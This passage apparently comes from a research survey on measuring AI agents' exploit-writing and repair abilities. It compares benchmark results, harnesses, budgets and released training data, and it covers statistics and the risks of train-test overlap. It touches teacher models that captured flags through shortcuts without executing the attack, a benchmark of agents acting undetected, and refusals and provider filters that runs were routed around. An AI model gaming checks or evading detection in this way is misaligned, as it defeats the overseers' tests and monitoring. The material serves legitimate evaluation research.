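These changes reordered the publicly deployed models. Of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the engine-primitive level most often in the uniform runner, ahead of GPT-5.5. With coaching, GPT-5.5 came first and Gemini fell behind both Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was so far ahead that the harness did not change its position.

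### ExploitGym's results

ExploitGym, by contrast, mostly relies on the vendors' own tools. In its main experiments, with a two-hour limit and defences off, each agent had one attempt at each task. Wang and colleagues report these results, where a model call is one request to the model:

| Model | Tool | Tasks solved | Calls per attempt | Minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 289 | 102 |
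| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 375 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 444 | 104 |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 286 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 175 | 76 |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 54 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 246 | 118 |

The tasks cover ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview solved more of the program and V8 tasks than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the solved tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview solved 45, GPT-5.5 solved 21, GPT-5.4 solved three and the other models solved none.

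The conditions were not equally favourable to every model. GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, which another company designed for its own models. Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their shared instructions may also have suited some models better than others.

### Why the older Opus model solved more

Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Both ran in the same version of Claude Code, so a difference in harness does not explain the gap.

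Differences in access probably don't explain it either, since all the main experiments ran under trusted-access programmes. Wang and colleagues still report 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, but mention none from Opus 4.7. But Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 experiments itself, so its access may have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

The grading also differed, because only the more lenient Claude judge assessed Opus 4.6. At that judge's error rate, one or two of the 15 successes would be wrong. The gap is also larger before judging, since Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags and Opus 4.7 captured nine.

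The most likely cause is that Opus 4.7 stopped too soon. Wang and colleagues found in the traces that it often ended an attempt early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. The average attempt lengths support this explanation. Successful attempts took about 102 calls for each model. Failed attempts, calculated from the published totals, took about 289 calls for Opus 4.6 but only 54 for Opus 4.7, roughly half the average for a success.

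The two models also differed in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Opus 4.6 ran at "max" and Opus 4.7 at "xhigh". Wang and colleagues used the highest available setting for other models where they could, and say they made an exception for Opus 4.7 because of the early stopping. The paper does not report how many tasks Opus 4.7 would have solved at "max".

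Persistence alone might not have closed the gap. ExploitBench's prompt already includes an instruction not to give up, and its coaching adds a prompt to continue when a model stops early. With coaching, Opus 4.7 spent 55% more per attempt but reached the engine-primitive level on the same number of vulnerabilities as without it. This is only indirect evidence about ExploitGym's easier tasks, because ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on and did not include Opus 4.6.

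The result is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at writing exploits. One team could test this by running both models at the same effort, with the same judges, and sending a message to continue whenever an agent stops early.

### Limits on turns, time and money

A budget makes models equal in one respect and leaves them unequal in others:

| Limit | Models at a disadvantage |
|---|---|
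| Turns | Those that work in many small steps |
| Time | Those that run slowly or have to wait for a busy provider |
| Money | Those with high prices |
| Tokens | Those that write long reasoning, or whose harness keeps resending a long history |

Lee and Brumley limit runs by turns because time or cost limits would penalise models for their providers' speed or prices. They point out that the number of model calls in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models under the same two-hour limit. But the lowest number comes from Opus 4.7, which ended its own runs after an average of 14 minutes. Excluding that model, the variation is about 2.5-fold.

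Calls per minute are a better measure of the disadvantage. GPT-5.5 made about 5.4 and GLM-5.1 about 2.1, so GPT-5.5 could make about 645 calls within the two-hour limit and GLM-5.1 about 250. GLM-5.1's attempts lasted 118 minutes on average, so the limit must have cut off most of them.

A time limit can also hide what a strong model could do with more time. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task. Opus 4.6 had found nearly all its successes within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. In ExploitBench, the successful runs of Mythos Preview took an average of 125 minutes to gain access to memory outside the sandbox. ExploitGym's limit would have stopped many of those runs before that point.

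One partial solution is the "working limit" in Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes as excluding time spent waiting for a provider or retrying a failed request. This helps a model with a busy provider but not one that is slow to write its answers. The guide also recommends an ordinary time limit, because the measured working time can be too low and an attempt may run much longer than intended.

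Turn limits avoid these delays, but the amount of work in a turn varies. Lee and Brumley note that the amount of text per turn differed about threefold between the models they tested. A turn is also meant to include only one tool call, but their prompt encourages models to make several in a single response. If such a response counts as one turn, a model that follows this advice can do more within the 300-turn limit.

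Papers should also say exactly what their limits count. In Inspect, a turn limit counts only the model's responses, while a message limit also counts tool results. A response with three tool calls therefore uses one turn but four messages, so a message limit would penalise making several tool calls in one response, which a turn limit rewards.

A spending limit restricts expensive models most. At ExploitBench's mean costs, $30 would pay for one average attempt by Opus 4.7, about 39 by MiniMax M2.7, or 15% of one by Mythos Preview. Such a limit makes sense for a buyer with a fixed budget, or for someone estimating what an attacker could afford. It is less suitable for measuring skill, and a price cut would let a second team run the same model for longer under the same limit. Inspect calculates costs from a price list that the tester supplies, so a team could publish its list for others to reuse.

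Token limits do not depend on prices, but evaluators have to choose which tokens to count. Inspect can count all tokens, only output tokens, or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input tokens plus all of the output tokens. Counting only output avoids penalising an agent for the length of its history.

The penalty for reaching a limit depends on the grader. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Inspect still scores an attempt that reaches a limit, but nearly always marks it incorrect. A tight budget lowers an agent's score less in ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. Either way, readers need to know how many attempts reached the limit. In ExploitGym's main experiments, GPT-5.5 reached it on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so both scores might rise with more time.

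### One common harness or the best one for each model

Lee and Brumley object that ExploitGym runs each model through only one vendor tool and so does not directly measure the model. They prefer to compare models in a common harness and report the effect of vendor tools separately. A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the model, and other teams can reuse it without depending on software that a vendor may change.

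The case for using the best harness for each model is that nobody has to use a common one in practice, and a customer or an attacker would probably choose a tool that works well with the model. GPT-5.5 performed worse at the engine-primitive level in the uniform runner than in Codex CLI, and cost five times as much. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure the most the models could do, and the vendors' recommended tools are a reasonable choice for that.

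A common harness is better for finding out whether a new model improves on an old one under the same conditions. For estimating how much damage someone could do with a model, the best harness is the better choice because an underestimate could be dangerous. A company choosing between products should test each model with the tool the company would use.

Testing all models in a common harness and testing each in its best harness can both favour one developer. Designers may have developed a common harness with a particular model, so that the others have to adapt to it. When each model runs in its best harness, the developer that spends most on prompts and tools has an advantage, and a vendor's own tool is not necessarily the best available. Testers could limit this bias by giving each model the same time and money for tuning. They should also choose the harness on separate practice tasks, because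 the highest of several test scores may be partly due to luck.

Running each model in both kinds of harness would show how much the harness affects scores, and it need not double the cost. At the mean prices in ExploitBench, the 123 runs of GPT-5.5 in the uniform runner cost about $6,300, and another 123 in Codex CLI added about $1,200.

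## Released training data

Changing the harness can raise an agent's score without changing the model. Developers can also improve the model itself by training it on security tasks, but outsiders can work out where that improvement came from only if the developers release enough of the training material.

### How a model learns from trajectories

Most of the published projects follow the same procedure. The developers prepare a set of tasks and have a capable model, the teacher, attempt each one several times. A program discards the failed attempts, and the remaining traces become training trajectories for a second model, the student. The developers fine-tune the student on these trajectories, continuing the training of an existing base model to make it more likely to respond as the teacher did.

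In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, where mₜ is the memory and rₜ the response at step t, fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(rₜ | mₜ)

The sum covers every step of every trajectory the developers kept, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's response. Because the memory contains whatever the teacher's harness put there, the student learns both to solve the tasks and to work with that harness, and a higher score may reflect either.

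A full release has six parts:

| Released item | What another team can test with it |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Whether any of them also appear in the test |
| Environments | Whether the recorded attempts work, and how another teacher does on the same tasks |
| Trajectories | How the teacher reached each answer, and whether a different base model gains as much |
| Filters and rejected attempts | Whether the selection favours easy tasks or shortcuts |
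| Training code and settings | Whether the same data produces a similar model again |
| Trained weights | Whether the reported scores hold, including in another harness |

### CTF-Dojo

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes 658 CTF tasks that researchers at Monash University and Amazon took from the public *CTF Archive* and put into containers. The language model DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote the files that build each container. The researchers ran this process three times, and 650 tasks built and responded correctly every time. They also tested a tenth of the tasks by hand.

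Two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, each attempted every task six times, with a limit of 40 turns per attempt. For 150 tasks, the researchers had at least one writeup, a solution that a competitor had published, which they could add to the prompt as a hint after removing the flag. The teachers solved 274 tasks. It is unclear how many of the other 384 were too hard and how many had faults that the automatic check missed. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per task and dropped very long ones, which left 486 trajectories.

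The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 and tested them on 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The largest model's success rate rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, or about 32 additional tasks. Half of these additional tasks were high-school puzzles from InterCode-CTF, 11 came from NYU CTF Bench and five from Cybench. The two smaller models gained 5.6 percentage points each.

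The CTF-Dojo paper promises the source code and the data pipeline. *Training Software Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, a copy of the project's README on GitHub, explains how to download the archive, generate the containers, match writeups to tasks and collect new trajectories. It lists neither the 486 original trajectories nor the trained weights, and the licence forbids commercial use. Another team would therefore have to produce its own containers and trajectories, and both would differ from the originals because language models generate them. If the model it trained scored lower, the team could not tell whether the containers or the trajectories were responsible.

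### Cyber-Zero

The same researchers had already trained models without any working targets. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 writeups and used two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 to simulate an attempt at each puzzle. One copy played the competitor and was given only the task. The other, which also had the writeup and the flag, played the terminal. It made up plausible output for each command and could give a short hint when the competitor was stuck.

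An attempt was kept only if the competitor found the exact flag, its messages fit the harness's format, the terminal output looked realistic, and a model judged that the attempt agreed with the writeup. Three attempts per writeup produced 9,464 usable trajectories, about half of those generated. The score of Qwen3's largest version rose from 22.0% to 33.4% on the same 323 test tasks.

According to a 2025 copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, the *Cyber-Zero* release includes the code for generating and filtering trajectories, repaired copies of the three test sets, and the EnIGMA+ harness. The README lists no trajectories or weights. A later Ecosyste.ms record shows that the developers updated the repository in February 2026, but its size grew only from 963 to 964 MB, so they probably did not add thousands of trajectories there, although they could have put them elsewhere.

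The README also sets a shorter limit for each attempt than the paper reports, at 30 exchanges between competitor and terminal instead of 40. A team using the README's default would cut off some attempts that the original researchers let continue.

Both READMEs report larger gains than the current papers, with 11.6 points instead of 9.9 for CTF-Dojo and 13.1 instead of 11.4 for Cyber-Zero. Milner and colleagues also cite the 11.6 figure. The difference is 1.7 points in both cases, and CTF-Dojo's README has the same final score as the paper, so the researchers probably revised the base model's score from 20.3% to 22.0%. Papers should report the scores before and after training as well as the gain, so that readers can see which score changed.

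### Releases in 2026

Two projects from August 2026 train on flaws in real software. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to insert 1,034 new vulnerabilities into 80 open-source projects. Each altered program had to pass all its ordinary tests, and an input had to trigger the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. This method can create more training tasks without waiting for people to find and disclose real flaws.

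Lbath and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to repair vulnerabilities and tested them on the 150 repair tasks in SEC-bench. The largest model's score rose from 58.0% to 72.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher. It reached 64.7% when it learned from its own successful attempts, so part of the gain did not depend on a stronger teacher. The second experiment is easier to repeat in future because anyone can keep a copy of Gemma, while access to GPT-5.4-mini depends on OpenAI. They state that their code and data are available on the project's website.

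In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called OpenAegis to trigger known vulnerabilities, repair them and answer security questions. The teacher model had written guidance on how to analyse a flaw, but OpenAegis, the student, did not receive this guidance during testing. With one hour per task, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym, compared with 29.6% for its base model, Qwen 3.5. It also beat two larger open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 (51.7%) and GLM 5.2 (43.3%).

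Yang and colleagues release the training tasks so that others can repeat the work. They also present OpenAegis as a released model, but say that it carries risks and that users should be verified, which would make the weights harder to obtain than the tasks.

### Data, base model or harness

CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero together come close to isolating the effect of training data, because both trained the same base models and tested them in EnIGMA+ on the same tasks. The largest model scored 31.9% after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories and 33.4% after training on Cyber-Zero's 9,464. The difference is about five tasks in 323, too small to show that either dataset is better, although the smaller models gained more from Cyber-Zero's data.

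Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of the base model by fine-tuning several models on the same Cyber-Zero trajectories:

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32B | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |

Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-Instruct started from almost the same score, but Qwen3 gained more than twice as much. Results from only one base model can therefore mislead readers about the quality of the training data.

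In the last row of the table, some of the smaller SWE-agent-LM's large gain probably came from learning to respond in the format the harness expected. The model had been trained on programming tasks, but it solved nothing at first because it failed to follow basic instructions. The larger version could already follow instructions and still gained 13.6 points, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

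A direct test would run the base model and the student in a second harness. If S is the score and h the harness, the gain is:

G(h) = S(student, h) − S(base, h)

If the gain nearly disappears in the new harness, the student model mainly learned to use the old one. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites a study of 16 general agent environments that makes this a realistic concern. Models trained on trajectories did much worse after small changes to the interface, while other models remained largely stable. Any team could run this test on a security model if its developers released the weights.

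CyberFactory provides some evidence on the same question. Its harness summarises the history when the model's context is 90% full, and the teacher worked with the same kind of summary. Without summaries, OpenAegis scored 52.1% instead of 58.1%. That is still 22.5 points above the base model's score in the standard harness, so practice with the summaries cannot explain most of the gain.

### Overlap between training and test tasks

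Public archives supply both training and test tasks, so the same task can appear in both sets. Shao and colleagues built NYU CTF Bench from CSAW, New York University's yearly competition. The CTF-Dojo researchers removed three training tasks because they were also in the tests. However, their paper still lists 18 training tasks from the 2017, 2020 and 2021 CSAW competitions, years that NYU CTF Bench also covers.

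Six of the 2017 tasks have the same names, apart from an underscore, as tasks in the partial list of NYU CTF Bench files on Ecosyste.ms: baby_crypt, cvv, grumpcheck, prophecy, serial and zone. They are probably the same puzzles, since the competition and year also match, but confirming this would require comparing the files. The teachers solved baby_crypt, grumpcheck and serial, so the training data may include solutions to all three.

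Training on test puzzles probably had little effect on CTF-Dojo's results. The three puzzles could account for at most three of the 11 extra tasks that the largest student solved on NYU CTF Bench. The teachers solved nine of the 18 CSAW tasks, and even if all nine were in the test, they could directly account for at most nine of the 11. Cyber-Zero excluded every writeup from the competitions in its tests and still gained about 17 tasks on the same benchmark, so a student can evidently improve by this much without training on the test puzzles.

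Overlap may matter more for CyberFactory. Its training tasks come partly from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically finding bugs in open-source software, and CyberGym's tasks also come from OSS-Fuzz. Yang and colleagues describe removing tasks that models can already solve easily, but their account of the method doesn't mention removing CyberGym's vulnerabilities. They release the training tasks, so other researchers can check for matches.

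There are three main ways to check for overlap:

| Check | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare names, file hashes, CVE numbers and the code changes that fixed each flaw | Edited copies, and different tasks that need the same trick |
| Project | Put all tasks from one competition or software project in either training or testing | Code that several projects share |
| Date | Test only on tasks published after the training data and the base model | Old tasks that organisers reuse in a new competition |

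No single check is sufficient to detect overlap between the training data and test tasks. CyberForge's inserted flaws are new, so they are unlikely to match a test task exactly, but the method copies the pattern of some historical flaws. A student model might also do better on SEC-bench because it trained on the same software projects. Comparing the 80 training projects with SEC-bench's 24 would show whether any are shared.

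The training data covers only C and C++, but Lbath and colleagues also tested the students on PatchEval, a repair benchmark in Go, JavaScript and Python. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, the largest student gained only 2.6 points on PatchEval, compared with 14.7 on SEC-bench. The middle-sized student gained 8.9 points on PatchEval and 8.0 on SEC-bench. Familiar projects or languages may therefore have helped the largest model, but they do not explain the results as a whole.

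Of the three checks, only the date check also covers the base model's earlier training, which may have included public writeups. CTF-Dojo would fail it, because its training tasks date from 2011 to 2025 and its test tasks from 2024 or earlier. A team that finds overlap should at least report the score without the affected tasks. If it has the trajectories, it could also retrain the student without the overlapping ones.

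### Correct flags and bad examples

An agent can obtain a correct flag without carrying out the intended attack, which affects training as well as testing. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo accepts a trajectory because of its flag, without checking how the teacher obtained it. In their own tests, 62% to 87% of the flags in each of four test sets came from an executed attack, so at least 13% in each set did not. At a rate of 13%, about 63 of CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories would contain no executed attack, but the true number could be quite different because the teachers and tasks were not the same.

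CTF-Dojo partly protects against shortcuts by varying file locations and network ports between attempts and, where the task allows, creating a new flag each time. A teacher model could still read an exposed answer.

The hints could also teach a student model to guess instead of investigating, because a teacher model that had read the solution might go straight to the right file for no visible reason. This could happen even though the researchers deleted the writeups from the finished trajectories and read a random fifth of the trajectories to check that no traces of the hints remained.

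One filter in Cyber-Zero compares the route with the writeup. However, the commands never ran on a real system, and the model simulating the terminal had access to the flag, so it could have output the flag after a command that would really have failed. Running the original puzzles would expose such mistakes, but Zhuo and colleagues used simulation because working copies of the puzzles are often unavailable.

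CyberForge and CyberFactory run their flaw-triggering inputs on two versions of the program, a test that is harder to pass by accident than a flag check. CyberForge also gave its teacher models no access to the internet or the correct repair.

A team with CTF-Dojo's original trajectories could test whether training on shortcuts produces worse student models. It could train one model on a random selection and another on the same number of audited attacks, then compare them on tasks without exposed answers. Publishing the rejected attempts as well would help others check whether the filter had removed good examples.

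### The case for release

The scientific case for releasing training data is that training is part of the experiment. If developers publish only a score, nobody else can tell whether the gain came from better data, a suitable base model or leaked test tasks. Releasing the weights lets other researchers check the score, but they usually need the training data to find its cause.

Releasing training data also lets smaller groups take part, although how much it helps depends on how much computing power training requires. Lbath and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for each training run because they trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, while Yang and colleagues used 256. A university group could probably repeat the first experiment if it had the data, but for the second it would need the trained weights.

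Lbath and colleagues argue that defenders need capable models they can run and adapt themselves, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect the whole codebase. Hugging Face's response to an attack in July 2026 is an example. According to Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, the company wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate the attack, but the model refused because of its safeguards. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

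### The case against release

The main objection to releasing training data is the risk of misuse, which is also why some owners withhold tests. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make it easier to train models for attacks. Although the writeups and puzzles were already public, turning them into thousands of usable training examples takes skill and computing time, and a release would save an attacker both.

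Another reply is that the trained models are too weak to matter. Happe and colleagues note that researchers often make this argument and that recent improvements have weakened it. It was reasonable for the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero students, which solved about a third of their test tasks and did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. It is less convincing for OpenAegis, which outperformed larger general-purpose models at triggering real vulnerabilities.

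The risk also depends on what the developers release. Weights are ready to use, but trajectories are useful only to someone who can pay to train a model on them. Examples of repairs seem less dangerous than examples of attacks, although both can teach a model to locate flaws. A list of training tasks contains almost nothing an attacker could use.

### Recommendations on models, data and weights

Happe and colleagues recommend that people who build offensive-security tools name the models and exact versions they tested. They also recommend testing at least two models, to separate the model's contribution from that of the harness. Testing two models in one harness shows only how much the choice of model matters, so measuring the harness's contribution requires a second harness.

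They recommend that model developers be open about their training data. They generally favour open weights because these help defenders and allow outside scrutiny, but make an exception for models with offensive capabilities. For those models, they recommend that developers keep the weights private and check users' identities before giving them access.

This exception is hard to apply because strong general models also have offensive capabilities. Kimi K2.7, a general-purpose model with open weights, solved over half of CyberGym's tasks in the CyberFactory comparison. A rule based on specialised training would miss such models, but many of them would be covered if the rule were based on capability. Restricted access also leaves a few companies to decide who counts as a legitimate defender, a drawback that Happe and colleagues acknowledge.

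Publishing training data can also undermine restrictions on weights. If a developer released every trajectory, a well-funded group could train a similar model without asking for access. Developers who consider that risk too high can still publish the names, sources, dates and hashes of their training tasks, along with the results of their overlap checks. CTF-Dojo's task list revealed the possible overlap with NYU CTF Bench, even though its README offers no trajectories. Vetted researchers would still need the trajectories to test the quality of the examples.

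## Comparing models when conditions differ

Testing whether new training data, a new harness or a new model has helped requires comparing two scores. The difference is due to the agents alone only if the tasks, budget, success rule and number of tries were the same. Published scores often differ in several of these conditions at once.

### Scores that cannot share a table

Percentages from different tasks do not establish which agent is better, because an agent that solves 60% of a set of high-school puzzles may be weaker than one that solves 40% of a professional set.

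Scores on identical tasks are also hard to compare when budgets differ. *CT0* (2026), a report on a security model, argues that a Cybench score reported without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model. Its own Cybench runs allow one attempt of at most five steps, so they are not comparable with runs that allow 100. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption schemes, the model Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 tasks in the first tier with two hours per task, and 47 with sixteen. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

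Raising an agent's token limit does not always help, even when the agent often reaches it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A much higher limit hardly improved its success rate. The same exercise also rescored finished runs at lower limits, counting a success only if the agent had stayed within the lower limit. A team can use this method to compare its results with those of a team that used a lower limit, unless its agent was told the original limit and adjusted its token use to it.

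How success is defined can matter as much as budgets. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which agents attack and defend machines. The defending agents succeeded in 54.3% of cases when they only had to patch, 23.9% when they also had to keep the service fully available, and 15.2% when they had to prevent attacks as well.

Two groups can also score the same benchmark differently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench with coaching. That score is the share of all 16 graded capabilities that the model reached across the 41 vulnerabilities. In Lee and Brumley's main condition, GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice on none of the 41 vulnerabilities. Either result could appear in a table as "GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench". A scoring rule that includes a check of the traces can also change how models rank.

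### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose an agent makes k attempts at each of n tasks, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if attempt j on task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The mean success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed:

Mean = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

The other common measure is the share of tasks on which at least one of the k attempts succeeds:

Any of k = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢⱼ

These measures can rank two agents differently. In this invented example, each agent makes three attempts at four tasks:

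| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 42% | 75% |
| Agent B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Agent B is more reliable, but Agent A can do more tasks if allowed to retry. The mean is the better measure for a user who will run the agent once. The number of tasks solved with retries is suitable for estimating what a patient attacker could achieve, as long as the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

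ExploitBench uses a third measure because each attempt can earn several capabilities. If Cᵢⱼ is the set of capabilities that attempt j earns on vulnerability i, and the grader checks m capabilities, the best-of-three union is:

Union = (1/nm) Σᵢ |Cᵢ₁ ∪ Cᵢ₂ ∪ Cᵢ₃|

Say the first attempt triggers the flaw and reads memory, the second triggers the flaw and writes memory, and the third only triggers it. The union contains three capabilities, although no attempt earned more than two. The agent may never have built an exploit that does all three. Lee and Brumley also let the agent keep credit for a capability within an attempt once a submission earns it, even if later submissions lack it. For a single capability, such as running code, the union is the same as success in any of the three attempts.

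A reader can sometimes convert one measure into another. If an agent succeeded in s of N recorded runs on a task, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is:

1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from N. With three successes in ten runs, the result for k = 3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. A team with ten runs per task can therefore compare its results with those of a team that reports the best of three.

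Without the individual results, readers can't calculate a model's mean success rate from the number of vulnerabilities on which it succeeded at least once. Mythos Preview ran code on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities in at least one of three attempts, so its mean success rate could be anywhere from 15% (one success on each of the 18) to 44% (three on each).

### Paired comparison on the same flaws

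When two agents attempt the same tasks, a comparison can use the tasks on which their results differ. The study by Heldt and colleagues, for example, used 209 disclosed memory-safety flaws. An attack succeeded if the agent's input produced the visible signs of the exploit, and a repair succeeded if its patch applied, built and prevented those signs.

| Agent system | Attacks | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
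| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 |

The two OpenAI models used the same harness, OpenCode. Let a be the number of flaws that both models exploited, b the number that only GPT-5.5 exploited, and c the number that only GPT-5.3-Codex exploited. If the models were equally good, b and c should be about the same. McNemar's test, without its optional continuity correction, measures how far apart they are:

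χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The table gives neither b nor c, but the totals limit both:

- a + b = 201 and a + c = 161, so b − c = 40.
- GPT-5.5 failed on only 209 − 201 = 8 flaws, and c can include only those, so c is between 0 and 8.
- b + c = 40 + 2c, which is between 40 and 56.
- χ² = 1600 / (b + c), which is between 1600/56 ≈ 28.6 and 1600/40 = 40.

If the models were equally good and the flaws independent, χ² would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of comparisons and would reach 28.6 in fewer than one in ten million. The gap is 19 percentage points, and the same limits on b and c give a 95% interval no wider than 13 to 26 points.

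For repairs, the gap is only three flaws, and the totals alone rule out a statistically significant difference. In the case most favourable to GPT-5.5, it repaired three flaws that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, and GPT-5.3-Codex repaired none that GPT-5.5 missed. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 was therefore clearly better at attacks, but these results do not show that it was better at repairs.

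Opus 4.7 produced its 167 attacks in a different harness, Claude Code, so the gap of 34 between it and GPT-5.5 could come from the model, the harness or both.

The models' ranking also varies by type of flaw. Opus 4.7 succeeded at all 20 attacks on use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at 17. A difference of only three flaws could easily be chance too. The more subgroups a paper examines, the more likely one is to show a large gap by chance.

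### Flaws from the same repository

McNemar's test treats each flaw as independent evidence, but the 209 flaws come from only 46 repositories, and flaws in one repository share code, build tools and input formats. An agent that works out how to build one program and feed it input can reuse that knowledge on every other flaw in it. Twenty successes in one repository are therefore weaker evidence of general skill than twenty in different repositories.

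Heldt and colleagues allow for this with a clustered bootstrap. They draw 46 repositories at random from the original 46, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the flaws in each repository drawn and recalculate the result. They repeat this 100,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

They publish clustered and ordinary intervals for each system's repair rate minus its attack rate, in percentage points:

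| Agent system | Difference | Flaws independent | Flaws clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −11.0 | −16.5 to −6.2 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | −22.5 | −30.8 to −13.9 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | +6.7 | −0.3 to +13.8 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

Clustering nearly doubles the width of Opus 4.7's interval. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so for this result the 209 flaws provide about as much information as 61 independent ones. The effect on the two OpenAI models is much smaller.

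The gap of 40 attacks between the OpenAI models would probably remain statistically significant after accounting for clustering. The wider confidence interval for Opus 4.7 corresponds to 3.4 times the variance. Dividing the lowest possible χ² of 28.6 by 3.4 gives 8.4, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. This check is rough because the effect of clustering varies between comparisons.

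The interval a paper needs depends on its claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of tasks it represents. For a claim about these 209 flaws alone, the interval has to account only for variation between runs, but for a claim about memory-safety flaws in general, it also has to account for the choice of flaws and repositories. Even a clustered interval assumes that the 46 repositories are a fair sample.

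### Which runs count

Before calculating any of these measures, researchers have to decide what to do with attempts that went wrong for reasons other than a lack of skill. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, test whether agents can complete 14 security tasks without revealing themselves or causing damage. Their rules and those of Heldt and colleagues agree on most points:

| Event | Heldt and colleagues | Dawson and Wood |
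|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Leave out, or replace with a new run | Leave out and run again |
| Provider blocks the request | Leave out | Leave out if the agent never used a tool |
| Agent reaches its limit | Count, if the grader finished | Count as a failure |
| Agent submits no answer | Count, if the grader finished | Count as a failure |
| No grade | Leave out, never score as zero | Leave out |

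The timing of a refusal can affect a StealthBench score, because a run is excluded from the results if the model refuses at once but counts as a failure if the model runs one command before refusing.

Dawson and Wood excluded Claude Opus 5 because it refused every task. They first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary, OpenRouter, where a content filter left 50 of 70 runs without any tool calls. They then ran it directly through OpenAI with trusted access and obtained 69 usable runs, in which it completed the task undetected 34.8% of the time. Had they counted the 50 blocked runs as failures, its score through OpenRouter could not have exceeded 29%. The 34.8% figure is a better estimate of the model's skill, but the 29% maximum is closer to what an OpenRouter customer would have experienced. A paper should report the number of blocked runs so that readers can calculate both figures.

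Excluding failed runs is safe only if the failures are unrelated to the likely result. Long attempts at hard tasks are more likely to crash or time out, so excluding them can make an agent look better. In the nonpublic part of their study, Heldt and colleagues excluded 34 of 288 records based on status information rather than scores, which at least prevents researchers from dropping results they dislike. They could not determine what caused the errors in two other records, so they repeated the analysis without any comparison that contained such an error. The direction of the result in each environment stayed the same.

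Readers can check how much missing runs matter by giving them the lowest and highest possible scores. In the experiment with GPT-6 Sol, 17 of the 20 planned attack runs had usable scores, and their mean was 0.118. If the other three had scored 0, the mean would be 0.10, and if they had scored 1, it would be 0.25. Missing data is a much smaller concern for the 209 disclosed flaws. Heldt and colleagues started with 212 and dropped three with incomplete results, which could change the gap of 40 attacks by at most three.

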